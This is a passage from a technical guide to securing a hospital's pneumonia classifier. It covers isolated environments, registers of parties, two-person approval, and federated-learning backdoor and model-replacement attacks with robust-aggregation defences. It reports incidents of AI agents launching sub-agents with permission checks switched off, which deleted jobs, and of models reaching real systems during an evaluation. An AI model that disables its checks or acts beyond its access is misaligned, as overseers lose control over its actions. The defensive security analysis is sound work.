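A hospital that had downloaded the model before July could compare the hash of its old copy with that of a new download, but one downloading it for the first time would need the developer's signature or a hash published somewhere other than the hub. Few users are likely to keep old hashes unless their software saves them automatically, so most had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation.

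### Separate environments and keys held in hardware

The March attack on LiteLLM succeeded largely because a scanner had access to publishing credentials it did not need. Dholakia and Jaff responded with a plan for four isolated environments: two for different kinds of tests, one for security scans and one for publishing. A hospital can divide the work on its classifier in a similar way.

| Environment | What it can access | What it must not have |
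|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Original images, image-processing programs | Signing key, finished models |
| Training | Prepared images, base model, libraries | Signing key, internet connection |
| Testing | Finished model, separate test images | Signing key, write access to the training images |
| Signing | Finished model's hashes, signing key | Outside libraries, patient images |

To check that the training environment is isolated, a tester can run a harmless program in it that tries to read the signing key and contact an outside server. Both attempts must fail.

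Separate environments limit what a bad library can steal, but they don't make the training trustworthy. The signing environment would still sign a model that an intruder had altered during training, and a backdoor would probably pass the tests.

A hardware device can protect the signing key from theft, but an intruder who controls the signing computer can still use the device to sign a malicious model. The hospital should choose a device that requires someone to press a button for each signature. An intruder who has only stolen login tokens, like those in the October attack, can't press the button. The person pressing it must also compare the hash on the request with the hash of the model that passed the tests, or she may approve the wrong file.

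This is practical for a hospital that releases a new classifier a few times a year, but harder for a company that releases software every day. Just before the October attack, LiteLLM's developers had temporarily widened publishing rights so two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers.

Cancelling exposed keys would have been an even simpler defence. The hospital could require staff to cancel any exposed key within an hour of discovering the exposure, and a tester could check this by trying to log in with the old key. As the October attack shows, deleting the file that contained the key is not enough, because somebody may already have copied the key.

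A January draft by NIST (2026) lists possible controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI models. They include least privilege (giving each person and program only the access it needs), separate test environments, isolated processes and an automatic response when an integrity check fails. NIST assumes that these organisations already have its standard controls for systems of moderate importance. A small clinic without them would have to put those in place first.

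### Protecting the weights against theft

The hospital can make SEC.RQ.13 and SEC.RQ.14 more specific by stating which attackers each platform should withstand. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale that grades protection for the weights of advanced AI models by the attackers it should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
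| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

A hospital's pneumonia classifier is unlikely to interest a foreign intelligence service, but criminal groups such as Lapsus$ attack companies that hold personal data. The hospital might therefore aim for SL3, more to protect its patients' images than the model's weights. The developer of a leading language model has to consider SL4 and SL5, because a state could avoid enormous training costs by stealing the weights. Whether a system has reached a given level is still partly a matter of judgement, because any testers the hospital hires to imitate a criminal group can't try everything such a group might.

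Encrypting the weights on disk protects them if somebody steals the disk or a backup. It doesn't protect them from an intruder on the running inference server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Special hardware can protect weights in memory too, but most ordinary servers don't use it.

Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave the server. At one megabyte per second, copying a 100-gigabyte language model takes about 28 hours, which gives staff time to notice, but copying a 270-megabyte image classifier takes only four and a half minutes. The hospital's classifier sends out little more than one number per X-ray, so its server could work with a limit of one kilobyte per second. At that speed, stealing the weights would take about three days.

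Local inference makes this kind of protection much harder. If forty clinics each have a copy of the classifier, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. Marchal and colleagues also note that the model's owner has less control over a client's machine and can't easily limit queries there. Where theft is the main concern, the hospital should choose central inference.

RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, and a platform that meets that goal may still let someone alter the weights. A limit on outgoing data won't stop an intruder from adding a backdoor, because that doesn't require copying anything out. The hospital also has to restrict who can write to the model's files and have a separate machine regularly compare the files' hashes with the signed manifest.

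## Limiting the number of parties to training and execution

Secure platforms keep intruders out, but some parties already have access. The company that runs the hospital's training server can read the X-rays on it without breaking in. SEC.RQ.11 therefore limits the number of parties in training and inference to the required minimum. Marchal and colleagues justify this by saying that every party can be an attacker. They mainly have distributed training and inference in mind.

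Suppose each of *n* parties independently has probability *p* of being dishonest or compromised by an attacker. The probability that none of them is dishonest or compromised is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one is equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of parties | At least one bad, if *p* = 1% | At least one bad, if *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
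| 40 | 33% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |

The values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for a hospital's suppliers. The table shows that removing five of the ten parties has about the same effect as making each of the ten half as likely to be bad. A hospital that can't do without its clinics could therefore ask them to use hardware login keys instead.

### Where the formula goes wrong

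The formula assumes that compromises are independent, but often they aren't. Marchal and colleagues give an example, though they don't draw this conclusion from it. They expect every worker node in data-parallel training to get the same machine-learning library from the parameter server. Either all the nodes have a bad library or none do, so a hundred nodes are no more likely to have one than a single node is.

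Suppose each party still has a 1% chance of being bad, but half of that chance comes from a cause that would make every party bad at once. The chance of at least one bad party among a hundred falls from 63% to about 40%, but the chance that two particular parties are both bad rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%. Correlation therefore makes a large group less likely to include a bad party, but it also makes any control that relies on two independent parties much weaker.

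A break-in at one party can also help an attacker get into another. In 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from the hack of Mercor, a victim of the March attack on LiteLLM.

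The risk also depends on how much data each party holds. One storage company might hold all the hospital's images, or ten clinics might each hold a tenth, again with *p* = 1%. The chance that at least some images leak is 1% with the storage company and 9.6% with the clinics. But the expected share of images leaked is 1% in both cases, because leaks from the clinics are more frequent but smaller. A single break-in at the storage company can expose every image, whereas the chance that all ten clinics leak independently is practically zero.

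Some attacks need more than one bad party. If two radiologists at different clinics have to agree on a label, neither can falsify it alone. An attack that needs at least two bad parties out of ten has a probability of only about 0.4%.

### What one bad party can do in each architecture

How far the formula applies depends on how the parties' work is combined. This table, based on the analysis by Marchal and colleagues, compares the effects of a single bad party.

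| Architecture and bad party | Damage to the model or its answers | What the party can see | If the party goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised training: server | Can replace the whole model | All the training data and the model | Training stops |
| Data parallel: worker node | Usually spoils part of the model | Its share of the data and the whole model | Training slows, or the server skips the node |
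| Model parallel: worker node | Can ruin the whole model | Its part of the model, usually with intermediate results only | Training stops |
| Federated learning: participant | Usually spoils part of the model | Its own data and the whole shared model | Another participant takes its place |
| Central inference: server | Can falsify every answer | The model, all queries and all predictions | The service stops |
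| Local inference: device | Can falsify its own answers | The whole model and its own queries | Other devices continue |
| Distributed inference: worker node | Can corrupt every answer | Its part of the model, and little or nothing of most queries and answers | The service stops |

In model-parallel training and distributed inference, every node's work affects the final result, so the formula applies in full. If five weakly secured devices share the inference and each has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance of corrupted answers is about 23%. If a central server with a 1% chance of being bad runs the inference alone, the chance is 1%.

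In return, distributed inference exposes less of the model to theft, because no single node has all of it. However, a node that also sends queries knows some of the weights and the general structure, which helps it work out the rest. A hospital that mainly fears wrong diagnoses should therefore avoid this architecture, while a company mainly concerned about theft might reasonably accept it.

In data-parallel training and federated learning, averaging dilutes crude poisoning, so adding honest nodes can even help. Updates designed to override all the others can still affect the model unless the server combines updates using a method that resists them.

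Adding participants makes the weights harder to keep confidential, because every participant in federated learning gets a complete copy. With forty hospitals and *p* = 1%, there is a 33% chance that at least one is in a position to leak the model. Averaging does not reduce this risk, so a number of parties that is acceptable for the model's integrity can be too many for its confidentiality.

With local inference, a bad device falsifies only its own answers, so this option looks safest in the table. However, a device's owner can study the model in private and design evasion attacks that also work on everyone else's copy.

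### When fewer parties make things worse

Giving one party more of the work can reduce the number of parties. If forty hospitals abandoned federated learning and sent all their images to a central server, there would be thirty-nine fewer training platforms. However, Marchal and colleagues point out that the hospitals would have to trust the server fully, and that an attacker who compromised it would get all the sensitive data at once. They call the server a single point of failure. For these reasons, they find no architecture best, even though SEC.RQ.11 seems to favour centralised ones.

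Concentrating the data at a large cloud company may still be right if its chance of a break-in is a tenth of a small clinic's. But the hospitals should compare the risks explicitly, because having fewer parties doesn't show that the company's server is the better choice.

The minimum number of parties should include those who oversee the others. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware and office space but can't see customer data or the model architecture. This adds six people who can leak secrets, but they can also find problems that Anthropic's own staff have missed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings.

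Evaluators belong on the list of parties because they may run the model. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment gave them internet access. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for the test.

Excluding people can also be disruptive, especially if the rule has nothing to do with their work. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers while it worked out how to comply. In IBM's *Anthropic dispute tests future of frontier AI access*, Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, says the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. He worries that such rules will cut American developers off from international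 talent.

Anthropic has since tightened access by other means. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began to replace outside software with its own. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay made time for a wider programme, of which limiting the number of parties was only one part.

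Replacing outside software removes suppliers like LiteLLM, but Anthropic is using its own model, Claude, to write the replacements faster. If Claude tends to make the same mistake in many programs, the company will have replaced many separate risks with a shared one. Whether this improves security depends on how well people review the code.

### Building a register of parties

To apply SEC.RQ.11, an organisation first needs a register of its parties. Each entry should state who the party is, what it can read or change, why the system needs it and when its access ends. In a test, an account fails if it has no entry or has more rights than its entry allows.

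Each source of training data involves different parties. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the company's sources as web crawling, its own products, licensed data, human annotation and synthetic data. A developer can sign contracts with the few companies that license data to it, but not with the millions of website owners whose pages it crawls.

A single organisation on a list of parties may represent thousands of people. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models to give feedback on them. The vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic later admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job at one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even if only one applicant in 100,000 were malicious, the chance of at least one malicious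 person among 50,000 would be 39%.

The register also has to cover software that acts on its own. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) stresses that staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because it has no record of what the agents did. A stricter register would require each agent to have its own account, with a list of what it may delete.

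### Least privilege and separation of duties

Once the register exists, the organisation can reduce what each party can do, which is often easier than removing the party. NIST's January draft applies least privilege to people, services and AI agents. It suggests giving each training pipeline and inference service a unique identity, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, models and machines. Under the draft, these rights would also change over a model's life. For instance, the hospital's image-resizing program needs the original X-rays only while it prepares them.

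Least privilege would have reduced the risk from the 50,000 contractors. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, though some feedback work only requires people to rate a fixed set of answers. A contractor who can only rate answers can still give dishonest ratings, but can't ask the model for help with a weapon.

Separation of duties means nobody controls two steps that should check each other. The engineer who prepares the hospital's images shouldn't also approve the training job, and the engineer who runs the job shouldn't sign the finished model. A hospital with only two machine-learning engineers will have trouble filling all these roles. It could ask someone from the security team to approve jobs, if that person has time to learn what the jobs involve.

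### Approval by two people

For the most dangerous actions, the hospital can require two people to act together. A training job might start like this:

1. The data engineer submits a request with the hash of the dataset's manifest, the version of the training program and the settings.
2. The system sends the request to the other approvers and never to the engineer herself.
3. An approver checks that the hash belongs to the dataset version the hospital agreed on, then approves the request with her own hardware key.
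4. The system issues a credential that works for this job only and expires after 48 hours.
5. A log that neither of them can edit records both names and the request.

To test the two-person approval rule, the tester tries to start a job alone, approve his own request, reuse an expired credential and change the rule by himself. If one administrator can switch the rule off, the hospital in effect has approval by one person. The second approval also gives no protection if an attacker has both people's login tokens, as in October's LiteLLM attack.

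The risk also grows with the number of eligible approvers. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that two particular people are both bad is 1 in 10,000. If any two of ten employees can act together, the chance that at least two of the ten are bad is about 43 in 10,000. Three eligible people is probably a sensible number for a hospital, because the chance is then about 3 in 10,000 and the work can continue when one of them is ill.

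Anthropic states in its February 2026 risk report that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Users of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen session. Anthropic does not claim to protect the weights against "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition includes the people whose requests need approval. Requiring a second employee's approval may still stop some of them, but it mainly protects against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

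Senior staff need the same limits as everyone else. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including chief executives. In the hospital, this means the head of IT can't approve her own request either. NIST's draft list of controls, which NIST describes as incomplete, doesn't mention approval by two people.

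### Contracts with labelling firms and cloud providers

The hospital can't manage accounts inside another company, so its contract with a labelling firm should name the people who will do the work, specify who vets them, and forbid subcontracting without permission. The hospital should give each person only the current batch of images and close their account when the batch is done. It should also require the firm to report a break-in within a day, because an attacker may use what they learn there against the hospital.

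Technical limits on access matter more than written ones. In 2026, a few contractors hired by Anthropic for assigned work exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets a program query the models. They then used models they were not authorized to use, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any model weights.

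A cloud provider is unlikely to let a hospital choose its administrators, but the hospital can ask for a record of every time the provider's staff access its machines. It can also ask the provider to delete the images and weights after each job, though it would have to trust that the provider had done so.

### How many people can access the weights?

Outsiders can't apply the formula to a leading AI model because they don't know the real value of *n*. Anthropic's February appendix on weight security lists ten controls but doesn't give the number of people with access to weights or training runs. The available numbers are for other kinds of access, such as the 50,000 contractors who could query models and the six METR employees. In the August report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six.

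Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of names would tell attackers whom to target. A rough number would reveal much less, and publishing it every six months would show whether access was growing. Governments may also start to set limits. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes an unpublished US framework with a 30-day review of new models. The models would reportedly be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employee access, which may apply to the developer's own staff.

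### A register for the X-ray classifier

Suppose the hospital's first register has ten parties. It leaves the maintainers of software libraries to the bill of materials.

| Party | What it can access | Why the hospital uses it | Access ends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology department | Its own images and labels | Supplies most of the data | Yearly review | Keep |
| Clinic A | Its own images and labels | Supplies data | End of contract | Keep |
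| Clinic B | Its own images and labels | Has a different make of X-ray machine | End of contract | Keep |
| Publisher of the public collection | Nothing after the download | Supplies rare cases | After the download | Keep |
| Labelling firm | 12,000 public images and their labels | Labels these images | On delivery | Remove |
| Storage company | Every original image, with patients' names | Stores the data | End of contract | Remove |
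| Cloud company | Prepared images, and the weights during training | Has the necessary GPUs | After each job | Keep |
| Publisher of the base model | Nothing after the download | Saves months of training | After the download | Keep |
| Data team | Original and prepared images, training jobs | Builds the classifier | After each job | Keep |
| IT department | Inference server and finished model | Runs the classifier | Yearly review | Keep |

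To replace the labelling firm, the hospital's own radiologists have to label the 12,000 public images. At one minute per image, this takes 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. If an hour costs €100, the total is €20,000, compared with €12,000 for a firm that charges €1 per image. The radiologists also can't read patients' scans during those hours. The radiology department now labels most of the training data, so one careless or dishonest radiologist can do more damage. A colleague should check a random sample of the labels.

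The hospital replaces the storage company with its own server and backup system, which cost perhaps €15,000 and take an administrator half a day a week. A less obvious drawback is that the IT department now runs both the storage server and the inference server. An attacker who wanted to both steal the patients' images and replace the classifier used to need two break-ins, but one administrator's password might now be enough. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the two servers different administrators. The clinics' signed manifests still protect their images against alteration.

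The hospital could instead move the storage to the cloud company that already does the training. This would remove the same party and save the price of the server. But the cloud company, which has so far received only prepared images without names, would then also hold the originals.

With *p* = 1%, going from ten parties to eight lowers the chance of at least one bad party from 9.6% to 7.7%, a modest gain for the money. The formula uses the same *p* for both removed companies, but the storage company could read every patient's name and X-ray, while the labelling firm saw only public images. If the hospital can afford only one removal, it should drop the storage company and check a sample of the labelling firm's work.

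## Checking the work of parties that cannot be left out

Although a hospital can do without a storage company, a federated project among forty hospitals needs the hospitals to take part. SEC.RQ.15 therefore applies to the model updates they send, which Marchal and colleagues count among the outside inputs to verify.

Each hospital can sign the updates it sends, which makes their origin easy to verify, but verifying that an update is correct is much harder. The hospital sends millions of numbers and claims that they come from training on its patients' X-rays. Without those X-rays, other parties cannot repeat the training to check the claim.

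### One participant can control an average

If ten participants each send one number and nine of them send 0, an attacker can make the average 50 by sending 500. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single participant who knows the other updates can force any weighted average to any value. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

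A model replacement attack applies this to a whole model. The attacker trains a copy of the shared model with a backdoor, then multiplies the difference between his copy and the original by the number of participants. The server's averaging cancels the multiplication. If the other updates are small, as they tend to be late in training, the new shared model is nearly identical to his copy. He may not know the number of participants, but *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that he can estimate the right factor by experiment. He can also train his copy to look as normal as possible before he enlarges the difference.

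The simplest defence is to limit the size of each update. With a limit of 1, the server shrinks the attacker's 10 to 1, and the average falls from 1 to 0.1. A real update contains many numbers. Its size is usually the square root of the sum of their squares, and the server shrinks them all by the same factor.

A limit on update size slows the attacker but doesn't stop him. If he takes part in a hundred rounds and no one else's updates offset his, steps of 0.1 add up to 10. The limit also shrinks large updates from honest participants.

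### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't control. Researchers call participants who may send anything "Byzantine", whether they are malicious or have faulty equipment.

Suppose that five honest hospitals send 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and two attackers send 40 and 41. The honest average is 4.2.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
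|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all seven and divides by seven | 14.6 |
| Median | Takes the middle number | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two lowest and two highest, then averages 4, 5 and 8 | 5.7 |
| Krum | Picks the number with the closest neighbours | 3 |

With real updates, the server computes the median or trimmed mean separately for every weight in the model. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one participant's whole update. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.)

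If there are *n* participants and at most *f* of them are attackers, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates. It then selects the update with the lowest score. Here *n* = 7 and *f* = 2, so each score uses the three nearest updates.

| Number | Three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 + 9 + 16 = 29 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 5 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
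| 4 | 3, 5, 1 | 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 |
| 5 | 4, 3, 8 | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 |
| 8 | 5, 4, 3 | 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 |
| 40 | 41, 8, 5 | 1 + 1,024 + 1,225 = 2,250 |
| 41 | 40, 8, 5 | 1 + 1,089 + 1,296 = 2,386 |

Two attackers working together can defeat the simpler rule of picking the number closest to all the others. One sends 5,979 and the other sends 1,000, which is the average of all seven numbers. The average always has the smallest total of squared distances, so the server picks 1,000. Under Krum, the distant 5,979 is ignored, and 1,000 gets a very poor score because it is far from its nearest neighbours, 8, 5 and 4.

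Krum requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3 participants to tolerate *f* attackers. This ensures that every update's score includes its distance to at least one honest update, even if all the attackers' updates are closer. Forty hospitals could therefore tolerate up to 18 attackers among them, and five could tolerate one.

The proof also assumes that the honest updates are random samples from the same distribution and don't vary too much. With seven participants, two of them attackers, the typical random error in an honest update must be less than about a seventh of the size of the true update. Training on more images per round reduces the error, but the true update shrinks as the model approaches its best state, so the condition becomes harder to meet towards the end of training.

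### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Hospitals don't all see the same kinds of patients. Suppose the 8 in the example came from a children's hospital. The hospital is honest, but its value has the worst score of the five, so Krum would ignore it. If this happens in every round, the shared model never learns from that hospital's patients.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness without sending anything extreme. In the mimic attack described by Zhang and colleagues, the attackers copy an honest participant. If the two attackers both send 1, the server receives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8. Each copy of 1 now has a score of only 4, so Krum picks 1 instead of 3. The median falls from 5 to 3. Checking updates individually would not reveal the attack, because the attackers' updates are identical to a genuine one.

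Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR-10). The table gives average accuracy under attacks that manipulate updates in the version of federated learning where the server combines them after every training step.

| Rule | Digits, similar data | Digits, different data | Photos, similar data | Photos, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
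| Average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

Krum did worse than plain averaging in three of the four columns. It was more useful against label changes and backdoors on the digits, where it cut the attacks' average success rate from 76.7% to 29.1%. The median did better than averaging throughout, but by a much smaller margin when participants had different data.

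Averages over many attacks also overstate how well the defences work, because a real attacker picks whichever attack works best. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), Krum kept an accuracy of 93.6% under an attack that reduced the median rule's accuracy to 52.8%. Under another attack, the median rule kept 75.7% and Krum fell to 10.4%. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that existing defences often did no better than random guessing when three of the ten participants were attackers and the participants' data differed greatly. Both papers propose a new rule, which is a reason to look for cases in which the older rules fail, but the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

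FLTrust does well in the table because its server trains on a small set of data that it trusts, then gives more weight to participants' updates that point in a similar direction to its own. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to projects in which participants that the model serves badly enlarge their updates so that the model improves for them. The size of an update is then weak evidence of whether its sender is honest. An update of size 6 could be a normal step of size 2, tripled because the model does badly at the hospital that sent it, or an attacker's step of size 6.

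The method uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out which mixture of classes could have produced each update. It rejects updates that are far too large or that no mixture could explain. On CIFAR-10, with four attackers added to ten honest participants, the model's accuracy under the worst of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for FLTrust and 21.7% for Krum. The method rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from participants that the model served badly. However, its guarantees assume that a class looks the same everywhere. Pneumonia may look different in a child and in an adult, and different X-ray machines produce different images.

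### When only a few hospitals take part

Most of these tests use ten or more simulated participants, but real medical projects are often much smaller. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules on real hospital data split among four or six institutions. With four hospitals, Krum can't tolerate a single attacker, and the trimmed mean becomes the median, because dropping the highest and lowest values leaves only the middle two.

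Giving larger hospitals more weight can make attacks more damaging. A weighted median sorts the updates and takes the one at which the running count of patients, rather than hospitals, reaches half the total. In a skin-lesion dataset, one centre had 53.4% of the training images, so the median always took its update, and the other five centres had almost no influence. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their numbers of patients truthfully, but a dishonest one could claim to have more.

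Without weights, most of the rules gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, with 30 patients, and the median gave it about half its normal influence. In the skin data, it was the largest hospital.

Malkani also separated two effects that most tests combine. If a large hospital turns malicious, the project receives its bad updates and also loses its good ones. He measured the second effect by training models without the hospital. When the largest heart-disease hospital attacked a project that used the unweighted median, accuracy fell by about 19 points, nearly all of it because of the missing data. The median had therefore blocked most of the harm from the bad updates, although anyone who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that it had failed.

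The median did less well against a quiet attack that stayed within the normal spread of the honest updates. Under this attack, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points with the median but almost nothing with plain averaging. Malkani's study is a single-author preprint that uses simple models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large X-ray classifier. His advice to check accuracy at each hospital separately is still sound. Before it starts, a project should also check that its chosen rule is valid for its number of members.

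### Secure aggregation

All these rules require the server to see each update, but a malicious server can use the updates to learn about patients. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 4, 5 and 9. A and B agree on the mask 7, A and C on 20, and B and C on 12.

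| Hospital | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 7 + 20 | 31 |
| B | 5 − 7 + 12 | 10 |
| C | 9 − 20 − 12 | −23 |
| Sum | 4 + 5 + 9 | 18 |

Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum. It can't work out that A's value was 4, because it doesn't know the masks. Real systems use very large random numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked update looks random.

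If C loses its connection, the server has 31 + 10 = 41 instead of 9, because the masks shared with C no longer cancel. Each participant therefore splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the others. If a participant drops out, a large enough group of the others can combine their pieces to remove its masks.

The masks also protect attackers. If C sends 900 instead of 9, the server receives 868, which looks no more suspicious than −23 among random numbers. Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't find their median, calculate Krum's scores or shrink any of them. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality.

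### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof eases this conflict because it lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a hospital can prove that the size of its hidden update is at most 1, and the server can reject any update without a valid proof.

Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, describe a system of this kind. It uses encryption in place of pairwise masks:

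1. Each participant encrypts its update with a new key. The encryption has a special property: the sum of the encrypted updates can be decrypted with the sum of the keys.
2. The participant proves that it encrypted the update correctly and that the update is within the size limits.
3. It splits its key into pieces for a small committee of participants.
4. The server discards submissions with invalid proofs and adds up the rest.
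5. Each committee member adds up its pieces of the remaining keys and sends the server only the total. The server reconstructs the sum of the keys and decrypts the sum of the updates.

Some earlier systems, such as RoFL, have to abandon the whole calculation when they detect cheating, so one bad participant can block the training indefinitely. Armadillo removes the cheating participant and continues. It always takes three rounds of messages, whereas its closest alternative, ACORN-robust, takes 9 to 13 rounds for a thousand participants. Extra rounds add delay because the server has to wait for slow participants in each one.

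Armadillo's tests used updates of up to about 16,000 numbers, and its designers consider large language models out of scope. An image classifier with 60 million parameters would need updates more than 3,000 times as long. The privacy proof also assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn private data from what it receives. A server that cheats could trick an honest committee member into revealing its piece of a participant's key. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses another form of cheating by the server by adding a proof that the result combines exactly the updates that passed the checks.

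Even a perfect proof of size is a weak check, because it doesn't test the direction of an update. It limits the attacker in the earlier example to a shift of 0.1 per round, but he can still choose which way to push. Forty hospitals that trust the organisation running the server may prefer to let it see the updates and apply a robust rule. If they don't trust it, secure aggregation with size limits is the better choice.

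### Trusted execution environments

Another approach is to check the program instead of its results. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what is inside. The processor can also attest to the program, which means that it signs a report stating which software is running. Suppose the hospital wants to train its classifier on a cloud company's server:

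1. The hospital prepares the training program and computes its hash.
2. The cloud company loads the program into the protected area, and the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The hospital sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report with the hash, the random number and a new public key whose private half never leaves the protected area.
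5. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and checks that the hash, the random number and the processor's security updates are right.
6. The hospital uses the new public key to send the key to its X-rays. Only the attested program can decrypt them.

Training usually runs on a GPU, which needs its own protection. Recent data-centre GPUs from NVIDIA can sign a similar report. The program on the main processor checks this report before it sends any data, then encrypts everything that passes between the two chips. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that this slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and that the slowdown nearly disappeared for large models and long texts. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data to and from the GPU, so programs that move data constantly will slow down more.

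In federated learning, each hospital could run the agreed training program in a protected area and attach the report to its update. The hospital could then no longer send arbitrary numbers, but it could still train on falsified labels.

The arrangement depends on the hardware, and *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) objects that this requires trust in the manufacturer. Physical access is a more immediate problem. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which somebody with access to the server fits a device between the processor and its memory. The device records or alters the encrypted data passing between them, and costs less than $1,000 to build.

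WireTap and TEE.fail could extract the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker who has this key can sign a report for a program that isn't running in a protected area. TEE.fail worked on servers with modern DDR5 memory and could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

Attestation therefore protects well against someone who breaks in over the network or an administrator who works remotely, but much less well against the company that owns the building. The hospital should still use it with an established cloud company, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, but shouldn't rely on it alone for a stranger's computer.

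### Repeating the work, keeping a log or proving it

If the hospital sends its own images to a company for training, it can check the result by repeating the work. Repeating all of it would double the cost and defeat the purpose of hiring the company, so the hospital might repeat only a random sample of the training steps.

In VeriML, the company commits to the state of the model after each step, for example by sending hashes, before it learns which steps it has to prove. If it knew in advance which steps the hospital would check, it could carry out only those. The proof also has to show that each step started from the result of the one before.

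Zhao and colleagues designed this method for a company that cheats to save money. Suppose the company charges for 10,000 steps but carries out only 1,000. Checking one step at random would catch it 90% of the time, and checking two would catch it 99% of the time. A saboteur is much harder to catch, because he can do 9,999 steps honestly and replace the model in the remaining one. Even 300 checks would find that step only 3% of the time.

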